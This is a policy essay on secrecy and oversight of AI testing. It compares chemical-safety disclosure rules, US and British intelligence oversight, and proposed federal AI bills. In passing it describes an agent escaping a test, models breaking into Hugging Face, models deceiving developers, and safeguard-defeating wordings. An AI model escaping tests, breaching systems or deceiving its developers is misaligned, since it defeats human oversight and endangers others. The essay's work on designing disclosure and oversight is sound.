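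The Navy relied on Exemption 2, which covers an agency's internal personnel rules and practices. Lower courts had long stretched this exemption to include records that could help someone break the law. According to SCOTUSblog's *Milner v. Department of the Navy*, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in March 2011 that the exemption covers only records about employee relations and human resources, so it does not cover a map of explosives.

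The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without ordering the Navy to release the maps. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 2 After the Supreme Court's Ruling in Milner* discussed other ways for agencies to protect sensitive records. At the end of 2011, Congress passed a specific exemption for military infrastructure information, including explosives safety information. To use it, officials must determine in writing that the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the reasons for secrecy.

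The ruling also means that an agency can't use Exemption 2 to withhold an alarming AI test result merely because publication might be dangerous.

### The explosion in West, Texas

On April 17, 2013, a fire at the West Fertilizer Company in the town of West, Texas, set off ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that can explode. The blast killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and damaged nearby schools and homes.

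The company had filed a risk management plan for ammonia but not for ammonium nitrate, which was not on EPA's list. Even if the plan had been posted online, it would not have warned the neighbors about the explosion. *Proposed Rule Doesn't Consider the Latest Research* (Chernila and Pacenza, 2026), a comment for an environmental data group, notes that the US Chemical Safety Board later found shortcomings in federal and state rules, including EPA's program.

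The company's chemical inventory, which it had to file with the state under a separate right-to-know law, was more useful. In 2014 the Texas attorney general, Greg Abbott, ruled that the state could refuse to release such inventories because terrorists might use them. Abbott suggested that residents ask the companies instead.

The refusal came a year after the explosion, so it mainly affected people near other plants and did not cause the deaths in West. A parent elsewhere in Texas could no longer find out from the state whether the warehouse beside a school held the same fertilizer, and would have to rely on a local official or the warehouse's owner, who might not want to discuss it.

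### Another reversal in 2025 and 2026

EPA strengthened its accident rules in 2016, weakened them during Trump's first term and strengthened them again in 2024, according to Earthjustice, an environmental law group. That year, EPA also put data from the plans back online in a public tool. The agency took the tool down in April 2025 after the American Chemistry Council and other industry groups, citing security, asked it to. EHN's *EPA removes public access to chemical plant hazard data amid industry pressure* reports that the tool had covered nearly 12,000 plants.

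In February 2026 EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposed to change much of the 2024 rule, including what plants must tell the public. Chernila and Pacenza point out that the proposal relies on a 2000 Justice Department assessment, and that EPA admits it is "not aware of any new data" linking public access to more crime. This is a serious weakness in a proposal to restrict access further. But the lack of new data doesn't prove that full publication would be safe, because the most sensitive estimates have been available mainly in reading rooms since 2000.

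EPA also argued that many plants already prevented accidents successfully, citing a drop from 147 accidents in 2014 to 81 in 2023. Accidents fell while the worst-case estimates were hard to get, so some improvement was evidently possible without publishing them online. Nobody knows whether accidents would have fallen faster if neighbors could have read the estimates online.

In March 2026 an explosion hit the Valero refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. The refinery's plan had gone offline with the tool, and Chernila and Pacenza argue that its removal left neighbors and emergency responders without vital information. The law still lets local officials get the plan from EPA, and residents can visit a reading room in nearby Beaumont, but neither option is much help to someone who first looks for the plan during a fire.

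### Where the comparison with AI works and where it fails

The chemical rules would work best for AI's physical infrastructure. People who live near a data center may want to know how much diesel it stores for its backup generators. They could read a hazard plan for that site without getting the plans for every other data center in the country.

The rules are much harder to apply to knowledge about a model. Reading rooms let visitors take notes because notes on one plant are of limited use to a terrorist looking for the best target among thousands. But the wording that defeats a model's safeguard would be short enough to copy by hand, and the copy would work as well as the original. Anyone with access to the model could use the copy from anywhere until the developer fixed the problem.

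The monthly limit would not help much either. At most 15 companies would have had to report under the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal, so a visitor allowed to read ten companies' files a month could read them all in two months.

Officials also can't use location to identify who is at risk from an AI model. A chemical release affects people within a few miles, so officials can check an address before giving someone extra access. But a model that can break into hospital networks may threaten a hospital in Poland as much as one next door to the developer. A regulator could instead give special access to organizations that use the vulnerable software, but there might be a million of them, and an attacker could easily set up another. When so many people need a piece of information, such as the model's success rate, restricting access would hardly keep it more secret than publishing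 it.

Time also matters more for AI. A chemical tank may stay in the same place for decades, and there may be reason to keep its worst-case estimate off the internet for that long, whereas a weakness in an AI model may need to be hidden for only a few days, until the developer repairs it.

RAND's tests are useful for AI, but its reassuring percentages may not apply to it. RAND found that terrorists who lack information about one target can choose another target or a different weapon, so secrecy alone often achieves little. A foreign intelligence service that wants the training method behind the world's best model has fewer alternatives, so keeping that method secret could make more difference.

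## How secret government activities are overseen

The public cannot look up a classified AI test the way residents can visit a reading room to see the worst-case estimate for a nearby chemical plant. It has to rely on legislators, judges, inspectors and boards who read secret files on its behalf. The United States has overseen its intelligence agencies this way since the 1970s, with mixed results.

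### When a democracy may keep a secret

Some policies work only if they are secret, but voters can't judge a policy they don't know about. In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argues that officials may keep a policy's content secret if the public can debate whether it should be secret.

Voters can debate whether police should use unmarked cars, and for which offenses, without knowing which cars they are. Likewise, they would not need to read the NSA's AI test questions to debate whether the agency should keep them secret. But they would need to know that the tests exist, who writes them and what the government does with the results. *Secret Law* (2018), a law journal article, proposes a similar principle for secret legal rules: "No Secrets About the Scope of Secret Law". By that standard, the White House could keep its benchmark secret but would have to disclose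 the scope of its testing framework.

People cannot debate a secret they do not know exists. Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010) calls a secret deep when a small group of similar officials conceals its existence, and shallow when the public knows what is being withheld. Most secrets fall somewhere in between, depending on how many people know, who they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it.

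The White House framework is a fairly shallow secret. Protect Democracy knew the document existed, so it could request a copy, sue for it and get a list of the withheld pages. If the NSA had tested an unannounced model and told only the developer, the test would have been a deep secret, because nobody else would have known to ask about it. Pozen suggests disclosing deep secrets in general terms, according to Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010). An agency could publish the number of unreleased models it tested each year without naming them. This would help, but the law professor Jenny-Brooke Condon points out that shallow secrets can conceal illegal conduct too.

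Overseers are supposed to catch such conduct. In *Secrets and Leaks*, Rahul Sagar (2013) doubts that they can, because legislators and judges often lack the relevant information and can't tell how much harm a disclosure would do. Suppose a committee wants to publish a test result and the NSA objects that this would reveal one of its methods. The committee can't easily check that claim, so it will probably defer to the agency.

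Telling a few trusted legislators everything would not fully solve the problem. According to a review in the Claremont Review of Books, Sagar argues that the public can't see how those legislators conduct oversight, so it will come to suspect them too. Sagar ends up relying partly on leaks, which are a risky substitute for oversight.

### What each overseer can see, compel and publish

| Overseer | Can see | Can compel | Can publish |
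|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional intelligence committees | Intelligence activities, with limits for some covert actions | Testimony and documents, by subpoena | Reports, usually after the executive has declassified them |
| US surveillance court | The government's applications and procedures | Changes to procedures, and cooperation from phone and internet companies | Opinions, after the executive has redacted them |
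| US inspectors general | Records of their own agency | Documents from outsiders, by subpoena | Reports without classified passages |
| US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Agencies' records and staff, including classified material | Documents from outsiders, if the Attorney General agrees to a subpoena | Reports without classified passages |
| Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee | Agencies' information, unless a minister vetoes access | Disclosure by the agencies, subject to the same veto | Reports, after the prime minister has removed sensitive passages |
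| Britain's judicial commissioners | Warrants and the agencies' related records | Information from officials, and an end to warrants they reject | An annual report, subject to the prime minister's redactions |

American law requires the president to keep Congress's two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit notice of a covert action to eight members of Congress: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior members of the two committees. Those eight can't discuss the briefing with colleagues and may have no expert of their own present. Congress can cut off a program's money, but the eight would have difficulty persuading other members to do so without telling them why.

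Either chamber of Congress can vote to release classified information over the president's objection, but in practice the intelligence committees negotiate with the executive branch. The Senate committee spent eight months in 2014 getting the summary of its report on CIA interrogation declassified.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has 11 federal judges chosen by the chief justice. To monitor someone in the United States, officials must describe the target, swear to the facts that make them suspect the target is a foreign power's agent, and propose rules for handling information about Americans. The judges hear only the government's side, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. They can hold a company in contempt if it refuses to obey an order.

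Inspectors general work inside the agencies they investigate. The heads of some security departments, including the Attorney General, can stop an investigation to protect national security, but must then tell Congress.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Congress created on the 9/11 Commission's recommendation, can only advise. Its statute, summarized in PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §2000ee*, requires it to report its findings to Congress, along with any dissenting views, any proposals that went ahead against its advice, and any subpoena requests that the Attorney General refused. The board's access to information has limits, and the Federation of American Scientists' *House Intelligence Bill Would Limit PCLOB Oversight* describes a 2015 attempt to deny it any information the executive considered related to covert action.

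Britain's parliamentary committee depends more on the government. It sent a report on Russia to the prime minister in October 2019, but the public could not read it until July 2020, after a general election. The judicial commissioners, who are current or former senior judges, have more power. A minister and a commissioner must both approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants, and in urgent cases the commissioner can cancel a warrant afterwards. The commissioners also have a panel of technical advisers, which the American surveillance court does not have in the same form.

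### Seven years of secret phone records

In 2006 the surveillance court began ordering American phone companies to give the NSA daily records of their customers' calls. The records included the numbers, time and length of each call, but not what people said. The court based the orders on section 215 of the Patriot Act and renewed them about every 90 days. The intelligence committees knew about the program, but the public didn't learn of it until June 2013, when newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

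In early 2009 the government admitted to the court that the NSA had been checking new records each day against a list of 17,835 phone numbers, only 1,935 of which met the court's standard of suspicion. Judge Reggie Walton concluded that a central privacy safeguard had never worked properly, and for several months he made the NSA ask permission for most searches. But the court had trusted the NSA's descriptions for more than two and a half years, and it learned of the violations only because government lawyers reported them.

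The court also took until August 2013 to write an opinion explaining why section 215 allowed the program. By then it had been renewing the orders for seven years, and the press had widely reported on the program.

Legislators who oversee secret programs can't always tell the public what they know. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. Wyden knew the answer was wrong but couldn't correct it in public without revealing classified information.

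The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examined the program after the leak and found it illegal in a January 2014 report, as PolicyRisk's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* notes. The three members in the majority pointed out that section 215 covered records relevant to an investigation, but most of the program's records had no connection to any particular one. The section also authorized the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain records, and did not provide for daily orders covering future calls. The board identified no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Two members disagreed with the legal conclusion, and the board published their dissents.

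In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York agreed with the majority, holding in *ACLU v. Clapper* that section 215 did not authorize the program. The court did not decide whether the program was constitutional. Congress voted the following month to end the bulk collection.

The surveillance court and the appeals court read the same statute and reached opposite conclusions. One likely reason is that the appeals court heard from lawyers who opposed the program. The American Civil Liberties Union could bring its case because a leaked order showed that the government was collecting records from its phone company. Four months before the leak, the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance program because the plaintiffs could not prove that it affected them.

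Sagar's explanation therefore covers only part of this failure. The NSA did mislead the court about how it used the records, but the judges and committees knew that the program existed and roughly how large it was. They mainly lacked someone to argue against the government in court and a way to raise objections elsewhere.

### Seventeen errors in four applications

Sagar's explanation better fits the case of Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign whom the FBI suspected of working with Russia. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, published a review of four applications to monitor Page. He found 17 significant errors and omissions, seven in the first application and ten more in the renewals.

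The FBI had not told the court, for instance, that another US agency had approved Page as a contact and that he had told that agency about some of his dealings with Russians. The FBI also left out interviews in which a source contradicted allegations the applications relied on. An FBI lawyer altered an email to indicate that Page had not been a source for the other agency, and later pleaded guilty to a crime. Horowitz found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had influenced the decision to seek surveillance, but he did not get satisfactory explanations for the errors.

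The court missed all this because it saw only what the government chose to submit, and nobody represented Page. The FBI's accuracy check required agents to keep a supporting document for each fact in an application. That can catch an invented fact, but not the omission of something in the file that would have changed the judge's mind.

Horowitz then examined 29 other applications. The supporting files for four were missing, and each of the other 25 had apparent errors or unsupported statements, about 20 on average. The Justice Department later judged only two errors in the 29 applications to be material. Serious errors may therefore have been rare, but Horowitz mainly compared statements with supporting documents, so his check could easily have missed omissions like those in the Page case.

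An overseer of AI testing could be misled in the same way. Suppose the NSA told a committee that a model had broken into a simulated network in three of ten attempts, but did not mention that the test software had crashed during four of the others. The figure would be accurate, but only someone who read the full logs and could recognize a crash would realize that the model might have succeeded up to seven times without the crashes.

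### What an overseer of secret AI work would need

The two cases suggest five requirements for a body that oversees the government's secret AI work.

Members of an oversight body need to be independent of the agency they check. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, objects that a developer "can't see or contest" the benchmark the NSA's director uses to decide which models are covered (Breaking Defense, 2026). Neither the NSA's director nor the developers should be able to choose the people who review those decisions. In *Opening Statement*, testimony to the privacy board, Bogen similarly warned against letting intelligence agencies evaluate their own use of AI.

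Oversight also needs technical staff. At the end of 2023 the privacy board had 25 employees and identified only one of them as a technologist, according to Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*. Its budget was $12.3 million, or about seven cents for every $1,000 of the estimated $175 billion the government spent in 2018 on counterterrorism, which the board was supposed to oversee. AI makes expertise more important because officials themselves may not understand how a system reached its answer. The law professor Ashley Deeks calls this combination of official secrecy and opaque technology a "double black box", and Just Security's *The Double Black Box* sets out her argument that it will make existing overseers' work harder.

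An oversight body must be able to choose which files it sees and get them without the agency's consent. It does not have to read every file. If eight out of 40 AI evaluations contained a serious error, an inspector who fully checked ten at random would have a 92 percent chance of finding at least one of the eight, but that chance could be zero if the agency picked the ten.

Someone also has to argue against the government's position. Since 2015 the surveillance court has been able to appoint cleared outsiders to do this in novel or significant cases, but it appointed nobody in the Page case. An AI oversight body could have one cleared advocate who argues for publishing a result, and could let the developer dispute a decision that its model is covered. The advocate would slow some decisions, so in an emergency the government might have to act first and hear the objections a few days later.

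Finally, the oversight body needs a duty to publish. The privacy board must already publish its reports as far as secrecy rules permit, but Just Security reports that critics, including a board member, faulted it for not trying to declassify its report on XKeyscore, an NSA search tool. A stronger rule would require the oversight body to request declassification and announce when an agency refuses.

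### American oversight in 2026

Existing American institutions are in poor condition to take on this work. In January 2025 Trump asked the privacy board's three Democratic members to resign, and he dismissed those who refused. Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Judge Walton, who had dealt with the NSA's phone record violations in 2009, ruled their removal unlawful, as JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025) reports. The D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, suspended his ruling that summer. It then put the appeal on hold pending a Supreme Court case about the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

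The Supreme Court decided that case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, in June 2026, ruling 6–3 that the president must be able to remove officials who exercise presidential power (Democracy Docket, *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*). The privacy board's case was still open in November, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the appeals court to protect the board. LeBlanc and Felten can argue that a board that only advises doesn't exercise presidential power, but *Slaughter* makes their case harder.

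The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has only one of its five members and needs three for a quorum. The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) shows that it also had quorum trouble before Trump's second term. In April 2026 its staff published a largely favorable report on Section 702, a law that let agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. The staff warned that the FBI might be searching this material for Americans too rarely. Such searches fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The staff may be right, but a one-member board can't publish a dissent, as the full board did in 2014.

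The surveillance court's latest ruling on Section 702, from March 17, 2026, is still secret. The judge raised concerns about the tools agencies use to filter the collected data, according to a source cited in Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The leaders of the Senate intelligence committee asked for the ruling's release within 15 days, but Demand Progress' *Trump Admin Misses Friday Deadline to Declassify Alarming FISA Court Opinion* (2026) reports that the administration did not comply. The 180-day legal deadline for releasing it passed on September 13. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit, sued for the ruling on November 24 (Rijo, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*, 2026). In 2025, the government released the corresponding ruling on September 12 (ODNI, 2025).

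The delay matters because Section 702 expired in June 2026 and Congress is considering whether to restore it. Surveillance under the March ruling can continue for a year. Members of Congress have the classified ruling, but voters can't read it. A duty to publish evidently needs a means of enforcement, such as letting a judge release a redacted version if officials miss the deadline.

### Where a new body could sit

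Several proposals would fill part of the gap:

| Proposal | What it would oversee | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI oversight authority modeled on the privacy board (Just Security) | National security agencies' use of AI | Full-time experts with access to classified files, training data and tests | The president could probably remove its members |
| Congressional AI Research Office (O'Keefe) | AI systems that the executive wants to use in sensitive work | Congress controls it, and each party has its own staff | No fixed duty to publish |
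| FRONTIER Act | Developers | Annual audits, with redacted reports for the public | Does not cover the government's own tests |

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes requiring the executive branch to get Congress's approval before using advanced AI in areas such as criminal investigations and domestic intelligence. Congress would have a new office with cleared staff and secure computers, so it would not depend on executive testers such as CAISI. Separate majority and minority staffs would also add adversarial scrutiny, although they might simply repeat their parties' positions. O'Keefe accepts that a gridlocked Congress may handle technical decisions badly, but considers the lack of a check more dangerous.

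The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, concerns companies. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, describes the bill's audits of developers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report each year on whether the auditors remained independent of the developers, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

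None of the three proposals directly covers the NSA's secret tests of private companies' models. Just Security and O'Keefe focus on AI that the government uses, and the FRONTIER Act's audits focus on what developers do. Congress could close this gap by giving O'Keefe's office the right to inspect those tests and requiring it to publish its findings.

Putting the office in Congress would also reduce the problem that *Slaughter* created, because the Court accepted that Congress may establish "independent agencies to assist it with its functions". Such an office could read files, question officials and publish reports, but it could not fine a developer or overrule the NSA. The privacy board also lacked those powers in 2014, yet its report gave Congress a detailed public case against the phone records program. Access would be a harder problem, because an administration could refuse to hand over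 a frontier model's test logs and delay the office in court until the model was out of date.

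## Dividing one report into public, confidential and classified parts

Developers and officials could settle many disputes over disclosure by dividing a report item by item instead of arguing about the whole document. Suppose a developer is about to sell the model that broke into a simulated company network in seven of ten attempts, and writes a full report on it. The table assigns each of eight items in that report to an audience, based on how the item's marginal intelligence value (what it adds to what a foreign service already knows) compares with its use to the public. An asterisk marks an assignment that reasonable people would dispute.

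| Item | Audience | Gain to an adversary | Use to the public | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute: 2.4 × 10^26 operations | Regulator; a range for the public* | Moderate | Some | A range shows which laws apply |
| Hacking score: seven of ten | Public | Low | High | Any customer can run a similar test |
| Test questions: ten simulated networks, two of them from the NSA | Regulator for eight; cleared people for the NSA's two | High | Low | Developers could train on them, and the NSA's two contain an unrepaired software flaw |
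| Summary of safeguards | Public | Low | High | Attackers will discover the safeguards by using the model |
| Details of weight security | Auditor, at the developer's office* | High | Low | Every extra copy is another target |
| Unpatched weakness: a wording that defeats a safeguard | Regulator and those who can repair it | High until repaired | High after repair | Early publication would mainly help attackers |
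| Near miss: an agent escaped a test, but an engineer stopped it before it did any harm | Regulator within days; public after 90 days* | Varies | High | Other developers may have the same problem |
| Internal use: the model has written training code for two months | Regulator; an outline for the public* | Moderate | High | Risks can arise before release |

Officials can classify the NSA's two networks because the government produced them, but they could not classify the developer's own eight networks, however revealing those were. The developer would have to ask the NSA for permission to publish a score that covers the classified networks.

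The right audience can change over time. Outsiders can't test the model before it goes on sale, so the hacking score should stay with the regulator until then.

### The four disputed assignments

A researcher who tracks AI progress would want the exact compute figure. The developer might object even to a range, because outsiders can learn little from satellite images and company accounts about how much compute any one model took. A range of 1 to 3 × 10^26 operations is a reasonable compromise. Readers could tell from it that the model is above the threshold in California's SB 53, which they could not tell from a range of 0.5 to 5 × 10^26. For the same reason, no published range should include values on both sides of a legal threshold.

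If the details of weight security never leave the developer's office, the regulator can't easily compare companies or check later what an auditor saw. This is a real drawback, but a file describing how every developer guards its weights would be one of the most valuable things a spy could steal.

A developer might say that publishing its near misses punishes it for being honest and will lead its engineers to report fewer of them. But the companies that an escaped agent might attack next have no other way to learn of the danger. Publishing after 90 days gives the developer time to fix the problem, though it will not satisfy anyone who thinks near misses should stay confidential permanently, as they do in aviation.

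California's legislature first planned to publish risk assessments of companies' internal use of AI models, then made them confidential. The public could learn that a company uses an unreleased model to write training code, and whether people review that code, without learning how much the model speeds up the work. Knowing the speedup would help a rival more than knowing that the company uses the model this way.

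Someone also has to check what all the public parts reveal together. For example, a reader could work out how efficiently the developer uses its chips by combining the compute range, the dates of the training run and a satellite estimate of the number of chips.

### Delays, ranges and yearly totals

Delayed publication works well for secrets that soon lose their value, such as an unpatched weakness. But it can't help a hospital attacked during the delay, and a delay without a final date can become permanent. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, sets no final date. If a developer supplies a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, it may postpone the public transparency report until it first supplies the model without those obligations. The regulator gets the report immediately, but the public never gets it if that never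 happens.

Ranges give readers a rough size, but other facts can narrow them. Suppose a developer publishes a range of 1 to 3 × 10^26 operations for one model and 3 to 10 × 10^26 for its successor, and an executive then mentions that the successor took twice as much compute. Readers can work out that the first model took at least 1.5 × 10^26 and the second at most 6 × 10^26. A range can also hide whether a model crossed the developer's danger threshold, as a published score of "five to eight" successes out of ten would if the threshold were six.

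Yearly totals hide individual companies' figures only if they cover enough companies. If a regulator reports 12 near misses at four developers, and three of them announce two, three and three, the fourth must have had four. Yearly totals also arrive too late to serve as warnings. They are more useful for checking on the government. De Mooy wants it to publish yearly figures on its secret model reviews, including how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. These figures could show that reviews were taking too long, but not whether the decisions were right.

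### Auditors, redaction logs and fingerprints

An outside auditor with a security clearance can read the secret parts of a report and tell the public whether the published parts describe them fairly. The public has to trust the auditor's judgment, because the auditor can't show them the evidence.

The audit must also have the right scope. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law under which developers would publish redacted reports and hire annual auditors. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that these audits would test whether a company follows its own framework, not whether its report is complete or its redactions are justified. Khan also warns that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use classified expertise in model testing do not yet exist in usable form.

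Developers may soon need many more auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor without a security clearance could fully check six of the eight items, as well as the compute figure and the developer's own eight networks, but not the NSA's two networks.

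A public redaction log would list every passage that developers remove, with its approximate length, the reason for removing it and a date for reconsidering the removal. SB 53 requires developers to justify redactions within each document but does not require a central list. With a log, readers could notice, for example, that one company cites national security ten times as often as its competitors. They could not tell from the log whether the company was right to do so, and an entry might alert attackers to a weakness that has not been fixed.

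A log also misses anything a developer leaves out of a summary without marking a redaction. Khan's proposal for a fixed set of fields in every report would help, because readers would notice an empty field.

A cryptographic commitment lets a developer prove later that it has not altered a secret document. It works in three steps:

1. The developer adds a long random number to the document and runs both through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing even one comma produces a completely different string.
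2. It publishes the string, which acts as the document's fingerprint, and keeps the document and the random number secret.
3. When the need for secrecy ends, it publishes both. Anyone can run them through the same formula and compare the result with the original fingerprint.

The random number prevents guessing. A test with ten attempts has only 11 possible scores, so without the random number a reader could compute all 11 fingerprints and see which one matched. The developer can also make a separate commitment for each of the eight items, so that it can reveal one without revealing the others.

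A commitment neither proves that the document was true nor forces the developer to reveal anything. A dishonest developer could commit to two versions and later reveal the more flattering one, so the regulator should hold a full copy and accept only one fingerprint per report.

In 2000, the NSA could have published a cryptographic commitment to a note explaining how it chose the seeds for its elliptic curves. Revealing the note later could have shown that the NSA had not invented the explanation in response to criticism, but cryptographers would still have had to check whether it was correct.

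### Public thresholds with secret methods

The government can publish a rule while keeping the methods behind it secret. De Mooy notes that the US has done this for decades with export controls on encryption and computers. An exporter can compare its product with the limit and find out whether it needs a license, without learning which codes the NSA can break.

For frontier AI, De Mooy suggests publishing the amount of compute or the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review, and classifying only the tests. A startup could then predict, before training a model, whether the government would want to examine it.

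One objection to a public threshold is that developers can stop just below it. A developer that stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 operations would escape a threshold of 10^26 with a model that was almost as capable. De Mooy accepts that companies can arrange their training to stay below a compute limit, and that cheap additional training can make a model more capable without crossing it. Encryption is easier to regulate by threshold, because an inspector can check a product's key length directly but has to rely on the developer's records for training compute.

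A secret threshold would make this kind of planning harder, but large developers could still estimate it by asking about several of their models. It would be better to keep the public threshold as a first screen and let the regulator add models below it, as the European Commission can, if those models do well on secret tests.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act moves in the wrong direction by letting the regulator raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. The regulator must consider improvements in algorithmic efficiency when setting the threshold, but those improvements are a reason to lower it. Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, so they would not count as frontier models under the bill.

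### How the federal proposals divide information

CSIS compared nine state, European and voluntary frameworks and found that all nine involve publishing a safety framework, often with redactions. The five federal proposals below, none of which is law, differ more in their rules for everything else.

| Proposal | What the public gets | What officials get | Who may overrule a claim of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
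| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (June draft) | Redacted frameworks and model reports; combined audit findings | Incident reports and audits | The sponsors' summary names nobody to review developers' redactions |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | No public reports mentioned by De Mooy | Notice of serious incidents, for congressional leaders and committees | Nobody mentioned by De Mooy |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Redacted frameworks, model reports and audits | Unredacted copies, incident reports and internal-use summaries | An under secretary of commerce, for assessments of the largest developers |
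| MONITOR Act | Not covered by Hashim and colleagues | Assessments by independent organizations before release | Not covered by Hashim and colleagues |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Not covered by Hashim and colleagues | Direct access for government evaluators inside companies | Not covered by Hashim and colleagues |

The draft of *The Great American AI Act* (2026) is the most protective of what companies tell CAISI. CAISI could publish such information only with the company's consent, and no government could use it to regulate the activity described. This should encourage companies to be frank. But the draft would also require CAISI to refer problems that auditors find to the Attorney General for enforcement, and a developer could argue that the ban on regulatory use covers those audits too. The section on CAISI would expire after three years, and the draft doesn't specify whether the files would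 stay confidential after that.

This draft would give developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft, cuts this to 72 hours. Neither proposal requires actual harm, so both would cover a theft of model weights that hurt nobody. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the FRONTIER Act includes cases in which a model deceives its developer, while the earlier draft does not. The near miss in the example might count as a "loss of control" under the FRONTIER Act, but the bill doesn't define that phrase, and a developer could argue that the engineer regained control in time.

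Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, calling the breakout "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors." But the bill makes incident reports confidential. The regulator would send Congress and the president only anonymized information each year, starting by January 2028, so the public would still depend on the developer or the victim to announce a breach.

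The two proposals also differ in how well they protect files from FOIA requests. The Great American AI Act specifically cites FOIA's Exemption 3, as Congress has required of new secrecy statutes since 2009. The FRONTIER Act cites only FOIA as a whole, and its exemption covers the assessments of the largest developers but not incident reports or the unredacted copies of other documents. A court might still respect Congress's evident intent to exempt the assessments. For the other files, the government would probably have to rely on the exemption for confidential business information.

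### Who could reject a redaction

A developer that redacts a transparency report under the July FRONTIER Act must explain the redaction publicly and send the full text to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official. SB 53 requires an explanation only as far as secrecy concerns permit, and doesn't require the developer to send the full text to anyone. Under the federal bill, an official could therefore discover that a developer had hidden the seven-out-of-ten score without good reason.

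The bill has a formal procedure for disputing redactions, but only for the assessments that the largest developers must obtain at least every six months. These developers have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can ask for a review if they think a redaction is too broad. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide and may read the full assessment.

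This is a much better check than any in the three state laws, but it has weaknesses. The Under Secretary can both bring a complaint and rule on it. Journalists and researchers can't ask for a review, although they may be the first to notice a suspicious gap. The procedure also covers only redactions in the assessments, so it would not open the NSA's two test networks. The bill has no equivalent procedure for ordinary transparency reports.

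Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues describe two stronger alternatives. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so a regulator could refuse approval until it had seen the evidence it wanted. The SAFE AI Act draft would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. A developer would find it hard to hide the near miss from evaluators working in the same building, but most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months.

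Either approach could give officials more information without giving the public any. De Mooy proposes that when the government restricts a model, its developer should receive written reasons with only narrow redactions and be able to appeal to a different authority. Congress could give outsiders a similar right to challenge redactions. A hospital that wanted the hacking score could then ask a reviewer outside the Commerce Department to read the full report and decide whether the developer had to publish the score.
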